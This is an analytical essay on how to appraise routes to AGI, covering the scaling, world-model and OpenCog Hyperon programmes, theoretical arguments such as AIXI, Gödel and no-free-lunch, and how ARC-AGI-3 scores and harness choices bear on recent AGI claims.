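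A serious research programme should be able to show that it is progressive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out two conditions for this: each new version of the theory must predict something new and unexpected, and some of those predictions must come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and the prediction came true after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, any new predictions fail, and its members only adjust the theory to fit known facts. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, then found an explanation when it happened in Russia.

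Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can also count as new if nobody designed the theory to explain it. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory explained it, and he had not designed the theory to do so. The amendment is useful for AI because most AI tests concern things people can already do. Passing a test is much better evidence for the method if nobody had that test in mind when developing the model. If the developers trained the model for the test, they have only accommodated a known fact.

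The objection to this approach is that degenerating programmes can recover. Neural networks had little to show in the 1970s, and a funder who treated Lakatos's test as an order to stop would have ended the line of work that led to language models. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that if the test tells people to abandon degenerating programmes, it will end some that would have recovered, and if it doesn't tell them to do anything, it is hard to distinguish from "anything goes". Lakatos answered that his test was for appraisal, not advice, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he never gave a developed reply, and the problem is still open.

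Lakatos's test sets no date for giving up on a research programme. He wanted people to treat young programmes leniently because they may need decades, but he insisted that members of a struggling programme keep a public record that includes its failures. That record is enough for outside readers, who only have to decide how much to believe. Funders, who have to decide whether to keep supporting the programme, can pay in stages.

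An AI programme can yield profitable software without supporting its hard core, a problem Lakatos didn't have to consider with physics. The expert system R1 saved its owner millions of dollars but gave little reason to think that more rules would produce general intelligence.

### The Heilmeier questions

Funders need something more practical. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a project, and the agency still uses them. The left column below paraphrases DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, and the right column adapts it to AGI.

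| Heilmeier's question | The question for an AGI programme |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Which definition of AGI is the target? |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | What can the best existing systems do, and where do they fail? |
| What is new, and why should it work? | What is the mechanism, and which step is still unsolved? |
| Who cares? | What would the unsolved step be worth on its own, without AGI? |
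| What are the risks? | How could the programme fail, and what harm could it do if it succeeds? |
| How much will it cost? | How much money, data and computing power does it need? |
| How long will it take? | What is the date, and what does it assume about funding? |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | What intermediate result would show progress, and what would make the authors stop? |

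The exams are the hardest part to get right, because nearly any improvement can look like progress towards AGI. Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). A good mid-term exam therefore tests the problem that is still unsolved. If that problem is how a system can keep learning after its training ends, a higher score in school mathematics doesn't show progress on it.

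Heilmeier didn't ask directly what would make the researchers stop. Failing an exam can be a reason to stop, but only if they said beforehand what would count as failing. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that the exam was unfair.

### McDermott's warning about names

Some proposals seem to have a mechanism only because their parts have suggestive names. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave pieces of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested that he call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding.

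The same test works on stored knowledge. A program of the period might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking a HAPPINESS node to a STATE-OF-MIND node. Each node contains only its name. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes McDermott's test for this case. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records only that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which looks much less impressive.

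Mitchell extends the warning to tests. When a machine beat people on a "reading comprehension" data set, newspapers reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the data set measured only a narrow version of that skill, and machines could sometimes find the answers through statistical shortcuts.

A current example is the "thinking" of language models, the long text they produce before the final answer. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that this text improves the answers, but denies that anyone has shown it to be a readable record of how the model reached them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, its researchers were impressed that the model wrote "aha" partway through a problem. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no inner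 state for the word to describe, and that the only change after "aha" is one more word in the text the model works from. That seems too strong, since a network also computes a great deal that never appears as text. But the renaming test is still useful here, because if we call the text "intermediate output", we have to ask for evidence that it is reasoning.

McDermott described another habit that matters for long-running programmes. In Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's summary, a researcher lists the faults of version I of a program and then writes as if the list amounted to having built version II.

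### Scaling up language models

Proponents of this programme claim that general learning methods, given enough data and computing power, will lead to AGI. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempted solutions, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. A model can also use more computing power when it answers, by writing a longer intermediate text or making several attempts.

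Pretraining comes with an unusually exact theory. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

*L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

*L* is the loss on text the model hasn't seen, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

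For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. If the developers multiply both numbers by ten, which takes about a hundred times as much computation, the loss falls to 1.81. That reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of about seven equally likely options to about six. The constants are less certain than they look, since a reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in the fit and put *E* at about 1.82. They also apply to only one training method and one kind of text, so a better method can reach a lower loss than the formula predicts.

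The formula doesn't refer to any task, let alone to general intelligence. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 11% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 95%, it will get the whole answer right about 60% of the time. A smooth improvement in prediction can therefore produce a sudden improvement in a task, and somebody who knows only the loss can't tell when that will happen, or whether any loss, however low, would be enough for AGI.

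The programme has made risky predictions, and some have come true. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI speculated that a large enough language model would begin to perform tasks described in its training text, because doing so helps it predict the text. A year later their GPT-3 could translate and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, without any training aimed at those tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of the finished model's loss, made soon after training began and based on models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. This is quite close to Halley's prediction of his comet's return, although the public has only OpenAI's word for when it made the forecast.

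The dated predictions about AGI itself are much vaguer. A prediction that something is plausible or may happen can't really fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year.

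Members of the programme have admitted some failures. The GPT-3 paper warned that training models to predict text might eventually reach its limits. The GPT-4 report acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to forecast, such as performance on a task where models had been getting worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. By then OpenAI had started to scale up both training on problems with checkable answers and the computation models use when answering, and reported that accuracy rose steadily with each. In Lakatos's terms, this was a change in the protective belt that led to new successes.

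François Chollet, who is among the best-known critics, said in 2024 that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, 2026). His claim is at least as hard to test as anything the optimists have said, because nobody can observe what researchers would have done otherwise. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% on his foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

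Of the three programmes considered here, this one has by far the best record of new predictions and results. Its weakness is that its hard core, the claim that scale is enough, keeps expanding. "Scale" first meant more text and bigger networks, and it now includes checkable problems, tools and longer answers. If supporters add a memory system next year and count that as scaling too, no result could refute the claim. A useful test would have a company list the permitted ingredients and forecast, before training, how well a model will keep learning over several months of use. This requires long-term memory, which GPT-5 still lacked in 2025. If the score stayed flat through two successive hundredfold increases in computation, that would be strong evidence against the claim that those ingredients are enough.

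### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language models are a dead end. He left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding. In July 2026 he was still arguing against language models at an industry conference, and Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) covers the reasons he gave there for leaving Meta.

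LeCun set out the mechanism in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which argues that an intelligent machine needs a world model to predict what will happen next and what would happen if the machine acted. The machine can then try out plans in the model before it moves. LeCun proposes to train the model with JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). One network turns part of a video into a list of numbers, another turns a later part into a second list, and a predictor learns to get from the first list to the second. The system never has to predict the video itself, so it can ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Training needs a safeguard, because the networks could otherwise make prediction trivially easy by producing the same list for every video.

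His paper is fairly frank about the unsolved steps. He wants the machine to plan at several levels, from catching a plane down to moving a foot, but he leaves open how it would learn to break a task into smaller ones.

LeCun has made predictions that can fail, and one of them did. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 chatbots could answer that question. A defender might say that the chatbots had the right words without any grasp of the physics. Popper warned about this sort of rescue, but it is legitimate if the defender also names a test that the chatbots would fail. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current type as the central part of an AI system.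 That prediction can be checked by 2030 at the latest, although people may argue about what "current type" meant.

The published results are real but small compared with the goal. Assran and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then plan simple actions, such as picking up and putting down an object, for robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The researchers acknowledge that the system was sensitive to camera position and struggled with long sequences of actions. According to Tech Times, preprints by people close to LeCun in late May 2026 supported the JEPA training target but also showed that current models are brittle. People inside a programme have little to gain from reporting brittleness, so the evidence of brittleness is more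 convincing than the evidence for the training target.

McDermott's test is worth applying to the phrase "world model". If we instead call it a network that predicts one list of numbers from another, we have to ask how much of the world those numbers represent. A few robot movements aren't enough to answer that.

ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who, like LeCun, see too many limitations in language models. But researchers disagree about which kind to build. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports that Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argues JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models, which produce the images themselves. If a generative model succeeds, LeCun will have been right that machines need a world model but wrong about how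 to train one.

Secrecy is a growing problem. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, names AMI Labs as an example. OpenAI is secretive too, and its GPT-4 report didn't give the model's size, but people can use OpenAI's products and see what they do. A company with no widely used product has to publish if it wants outsiders to believe in its progress.

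The programme is only a few years old in this form, so Lakatos would tell us to be lenient. A good interim test would compare LeCun's system with a robot controlled by a language model on a household task with many steps, in homes the developers have never seen. LeCun's hard core implies that his system should win clearly. If it keeps losing as both systems improve, he will have less and less reason to call language models a dead end.

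### OpenCog Hyperon

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has worked on a very different design since the 2000s. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel and colleagues, 2023) describes the latest version, which stores all its knowledge in one large network of linked symbols called the Atomspace. Several methods work together on this network: logical reasoning with uncertain facts, a search that evolves small programs, neural networks, and a procedure for choosing which items to focus on. The programs are also stored in the network, so the system can inspect and rewrite them.

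The hard core of Hyperon is an idea that Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. Each method gets stuck on some problems that the others are supposed to help solve, so that together they achieve much more than they would separately. How to make this work is still unsolved. The methods already existed, so the case for Hyperon depends on what happens when they are combined at a large scale.

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*. The ten years passed, but the condition in the title lets him say that nobody tried hard enough. He may have a point, since money and people do affect how fast a programme moves, but the excuse has become weaker with time. SingularityNET, the organisation he founded, raised about $36 million in 2017, which is a lot for a small research group, though only a few per cent of what AMI Labs has. In 2024 he said that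 human-level AGI could plausibly arrive between 2027 and 2032. That forecast is about when AGI will arrive, not how. If another company builds AGI from a language model in 2029, the forecast will have come true, but that won't be evidence that Hyperon works.

Hyperon's published output consists mainly of designs, a programming language called MeTTa and software tools. Other people can inspect this work, which is more than most companies allow. But it doesn't include a surprising success on an outsider's test, which the programme would need to be progressive in Lakatos's sense. SingularityNET has also opened an early product, Omega Hive Alpha, which it advertises as "teams of AI minds". McDermott would probably have asked how the product would look if the "minds" were called G0034s, a name that doesn't imply intelligence.

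The developers admit that the original OpenCog was too slow and too hard to use, so they rewrote it from scratch. The admission is honest and the response sensible, but it leaves them open to the mistake McDermott described. The old version's faults show that it needed replacing, but they don't show that slowness kept it from general intelligence.

The most general argument against designs like this comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over seventy years of AI research, methods that use more computation have beaten those built on researchers' own ideas about thinking. Goertzel can reply that Hyperon also learns and can use a language model as one of its parts.

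There is some evidence that combining symbols and neural networks helps, though it comes from a system other than Hyperon. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a puzzle-solver with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the winning neural entry from 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The neural entry alone had scored 24% in the original contest, but the two figures may come from different puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and their result supports hybrids in general far more than Hyperon in particular.

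Goertzel's group could run a similar experiment on its own system with fairly modest resources. The group would test Hyperon on a set of new problems, then remove one method at a time and retest it with the same amount of computing. Cognitive synergy implies that the full system should solve many problems that none of its parts can solve alone. If a language model does just as well without the other methods, they aren't contributing, and the group would have a good reason to stop or to change the hard core.

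## Can a theoretical argument show that a route will work or must fail?

Experiments on a research programme can take years, and its members can still explain away poor results. It would be quicker to prove from general principles that a method must produce general intelligence, or that it never can. Researchers have published mathematical arguments for both conclusions. The mathematics in the best-known ones is mostly sound, but it tends to apply to something slightly different from the machine that people want to build.

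### AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can build

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined a perfectly general agent called AIXI. It acts in a world it knows nothing about, and after each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter argues that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

AIXI considers every computer program that could be simulating its world and discards those that disagree with what it has seen so far. It then follows the policy *p* that gives the largest value of this sum over the remaining programs *q*:

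*Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q)*

A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. *R(p, q)* is the total reward the agent would collect from now until the end of its life if it followed *p* in the world that *q* simulates. *ℓ(q)* is the length of *q* in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations of the world count for more. Hutter took this weighting from Ray Solomonoff.

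Suppose that only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. Going left earns 1 point if the shorter program describes the world, and nothing otherwise. Going right earns 5 points if the longer program does, and nothing otherwise. AIXI goes left, because 8 × 1 is more than 1 × 5. If going right earned 10 points, it would go right. Its next observation may eliminate one of the programs.

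AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across these possible worlds, weighted this way. But the weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language can make AIXI perform very poorly. For example, the language can give most of the weight to a world where any departure from a fixed routine ends all rewards forever. AIXI then keeps to the routine and never discovers that the danger isn't real.

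A more serious limitation is that AIXI is incomputable, which means that no computer could run it exactly, however fast. Comparing the programs would require determining which of them eventually produce an output and which run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Hutter wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI was at least "limit-computable", meaning that a program could produce an endless series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although a version that only has to come close to the best reward is.

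Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* also describes a restricted version that computers could in principle run. This version considers only programs of up to *l* bits and allows each *t* steps per decision, so a decision takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. With *l* = 300, enough for about 37 characters of text, 2^*l* is already larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

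AIXI is therefore a definition of ideal behaviour for an agent with unlimited computing power. Using it to support a claim about a route requires the further premise that some approximation practical enough to run keeps most of the ability. Only experiments can establish that. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues built an approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man, a respectable result but a long way from general intelligence. AIXI leaves out the problem of acting intelligently with very limited computing power, which brains solve.

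The universal approximation theorems for neural networks leave a similar gap. They show that a large enough network can approximate almost any mathematical function, presumably including whatever a brain computes, but not that training will find the right parameters or that the network would be practical to build and run. The theorems also applied to the networks of 1990, which could do very little.

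### The Gödel argument

J. R. Lucas argued that people can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true, while the machine can't. The sentence amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his reasoning that if the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false, but a consistent system proves only truths. The system therefore can't prove the formula, which makes the formula true.

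The steps work only if the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960 that a machine can prove that *if* its system is consistent, then the formula is true, but it can't prove that its system is consistent. To do better than the machine, Lucas would have to know that his own reasoning, written out as a formal system, contains no contradictions, and few people could honestly claim to know that about their own reasoning.

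Armstrong and colleagues find that Lucas tacitly treats a real program as if it were a logically omniscient system, one that instantly proves everything its rules allow. A single contradiction would make such a system useless, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. But people regularly contradict themselves and carry on thinking, and a program can also make mistakes and correct them, even though the chip it runs on follows strict rules.

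The argument would also apply to people. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction. If this kind of limit showed that a machine isn't intelligent, it would also show that Lucas isn't.

The physicist Roger Penrose, who defended the argument in the 1990s, accepted that it requires the brain to do something unusual. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes him as holding that human thought may in some sense be a computation that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could carry out. This might be true, but it is a claim about how brains work, so the evidence would have to come from physics and neuroscience rather than logic.

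Armstrong and colleagues extracted a modest but vague prediction, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AIs. A sharper version would be that AIs as good as professional mathematicians at other problems will reliably fail at problems about the AIs' own reasoning that the mathematicians can solve. If they don't fail, Gödel's theorem is still true, but there is no sign that it limits machines in the way Lucas thought.

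### No free lunch

Bruce Edmonds based his argument against universal intelligence on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. A light that is either on or off each day illustrates the idea. Suppose you have watched it for two days and want to predict the third. Whatever you saw, two of the eight possible three-day records fit, one ending with the light on and one with it off. Averaged over all eight records, every method of prediction is right half the time, so predicting "the same as yesterday" does no better than predicting the opposite or tossing a coin.

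The same holds for more complicated problems if every possible problem gets equal weight. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists versions for learning from labelled examples and for searching for the best solution. It also lists "free lunch" results for some continuous and coevolutionary problems, so the conclusion doesn't hold under all conditions.

The argument depends on giving every possible labelling equal weight. There are about 10^30 black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, and 2^(10^30) ways to label each one "cat" or "not cat". In nearly all of these labellings the labels are random, so two pictures that differ by one pixel are as likely to have different labels as the same one. Nobody has any use for a machine that could learn such a labelling from examples. No person could learn one either, and their guesses about new pictures would be no better than coin flips, so by this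 argument human intelligence wouldn't be general.

The problems people face have a great deal of structure. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that a good model exists for any particular computable function, even though no model is best for all of them. A method's success depends on its inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it finds most easily. Convolutional networks, for example, detect the same features everywhere in an image, which suits photographs. AIXI is biased toward simple worlds, which is why the theorems don't reduce it to guessing.

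The theorems do refute the claim that a method can learn anything at all from data without assumptions. They are also a reminder that learning from experience works only because the world happens to be regular, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century. So it is reasonable to ask a company with a supposedly universal method which problems the method suits and where it should do badly, and the answer would be a testable prediction.

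### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more recent argument against today's methods in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with human-like behaviour can exist, but they claim to prove that finding one by learning from data would take an impossibly long time.

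They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution *D*. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with something a human might do in it. For every situation there is a set *B(s)* of human-like behaviours within the set *B* of all possible behaviours. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a limit *K*, such that for a situation drawn at random

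*Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)*

The fraction is the chance of acting like a human by picking a behaviour at random. *ε(n)* is the margin by which the program must beat that chance. The margin can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. If *n* is 1,000 and the power is 2, beating chance by one in a million is enough. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, and its probability of success can be just as small.

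The other premises also make her task easier. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is too hard under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The puzzle supplies samples of bit strings, each with a one-bit label, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The argument then goes as follows:

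1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method that always works.
2. Give it the samples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the method can't exist.

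"Intractable" here means that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The paper assumes without proof that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve) and that random numbers don't help, as most computer scientists believe. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks.

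### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy objects to the second step. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as a distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a reasonably fast program can sample from. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on Hirahara's puzzle, which has nothing to do with humans. So the proof shows only that no fast method can learn from *every* such distribution, and computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s.

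Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify ImageNet pictures, but a neural network did so in 2012. His simpler example answers the objection that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as problems grow. A machine can easily learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is below a certain level, however many pixels the image has, but the same proof would imply that this is intractable too.

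The error is to infer that a particular case is hard because the worst case is. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is intractable in general, but easy if each condition mentions only two variables. The same distinction undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Her perfect data make it easier, but she must succeed with any distribution, which may make it much harder.

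Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows data unlike anything people do, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It might instead focus on people carrying out arbitrary algorithms, since some algorithms are very hard to learn from their results. But people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. If the training data include this written work, the learning problem may become easy. The problem is certainly impossible if somebody hides a secret code book from the learner, but we learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that.

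His objection to the proof succeeds, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour *is* learnable. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original argument, has since accepted his reply, according to Guerzhoy's 2026 paper. Van Rooij repeats that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's 2026 announcement of her new paper with Guest. She refers to the earlier research there but doesn't address the objection.

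The existence of human beings is another difficulty for the argument, because evolution, a physical process, produced creatures with human-level language. Guerzhoy argues in the 2026 paper that if producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second option is less absurd than it sounds, because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to ask the question. We would see the same thing whether intelligence evolves on one Earth-like planet in 10 or one in 10^1,000. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses it. Shulman and Bostrom still thought that the argument from evolution survives, partly because octopuses, crows and elephants developed some of the same abilities separately, and our own existence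 didn't depend on that.

Van Rooij and colleagues predict from their theorem that rigorous tests will always expose an AI as unlike a human. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. This prediction can't fail, because any test the AI passes is counted as too easy. But they also say that existing AIs miss even the low standard in the formula, and that the result covers separate abilities such as language, which can be checked. If the situation is a piece of text and the behaviour is the next token, the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section narrows tens of thousands of options to the equivalent of about seven. This is far better than chance, and predictions generally improve as the preceding text gets longer. Writing is only part of human behaviour, and no finite test can refute a theorem about unlimited growth, but the evidence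 so far goes against their claim about existing systems.

### A procedure for the next argument

The same few checks would have exposed the gap in each of these cases:

1. **State the theorem exactly.** Guerzhoy's 2026 paper separates claims that human-level language is uncomputable, that computing it takes too long, that a network can't represent it, that a network can't learn it from a feasible amount of data, and that it isn't computation at all. Many sceptical arguments turn out to be about learning. He reads Yann LeCun's case for world models this way, since a large network could probably represent such a model and the doubt is whether text alone can teach it.
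2. **List what it assumes about machines and tasks.** Check that each term means the same in the proof as in the headline. "Optimal", "all problems" and *D* all changed meaning on the way.
3. **Try the argument on human brains and on systems that already exist.** If it rules them out, something is wrong with it. For an optimistic argument, ask whether it would also have guaranteed success for methods that failed.
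4. **Extract the weaker prediction that someone can test.** Agree on the test before looking at the results.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because engineers would have to model systems that mathematics can't adequately model. It rejects the common reply that brains are physical, that computers can simulate anything physical, and that a computer can therefore do whatever a brain does. Apart from the paper's objections, that reply has two weaknesses. It rests on a principle about physics that nobody has proved, and it supports only the claim that AGI is possible in principle, because the simulation might need more computing power than anyone will ever have.

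But the thesis also makes a questionable assumption, that people must have an adequate mathematical model of a thing before they can build something that does the same job. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model, and engineers have built good translation systems without an adequate mathematical theory of language. A defender can correctly answer that translation isn't general intelligence, but then the argument depends on what counts as "adequate". To make the thesis testable, its defenders could choose a task, such as advising a stranger through a month of unexpected problems, and name an error rate that no AI will ever get below. An AI that did better would refute that prediction, and one that kept failing despite much more training would give the thesis some support that mathematics alone can't.

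## What do benchmark scores and demonstrations show?

Most claims that AGI has already arrived are based on test results. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said people might decide in a few years that AGI arrived around this time, perhaps with this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, whose chip company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". The Australian news site Information Age reports both remarks. Brockman went further in an interview quoted by the AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

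Neither man defined AGI or named a test that would settle the matter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting it was "sort of" here. Listeners therefore have to work out for themselves which results could support the claim. Brockman publicised a result on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games from François Chollet's foundation. On 3 September he wrote that it was "now saturated", meaning scores had reached the top of the scale.

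### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. In one maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, the player gets no instructions and has to discover what the guards do. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a lesson.

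The score for a completed level, as *ARC-AGI-3* defines it, is

*(h / a)²*

where *h* is the number of moves in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI made. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 50 gets 4%. The testers stop the run if it needs more than that. A cap prevents a lucky shortcut from earning much more than full marks, later levels count for more than early ones, and an unfinished level scores zero. A low score can therefore mean that the AI finished the games slowly, not that it failed them.

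To find *h*, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 people. Usually about ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt at it. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's number of moves, but found that one lucky early choice could set a target that nobody could fairly be expected to match.

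The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people completed each one. People completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games, which are easier than the others. The baseline leaves out anyone who got stuck on a level, so it sets a higher standard than an average person's performance.

In another respect, the baseline is lenient. Participants earned their bonus for finishing games, not for using fewer moves, and pressing a few keys to see what happens takes a person almost no effort. Nobody told the AI models how the scoring worked either, so the comparison isn't unfair, but the number of moves is an imperfect measure of how quickly people learn.

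### Which harness is fair?

In March 2026 the leading models all scored below 1%. Six months later the foundation tested Astra on 55 games that it hasn't published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two harnesses and six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works on a problem before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
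|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and compresses the record of the game when it grows too long. The choice of harness affected scores far more than reasoning effort did. With the provider's harness and no extra reasoning, Astra easily beat its best score with the standard harness.

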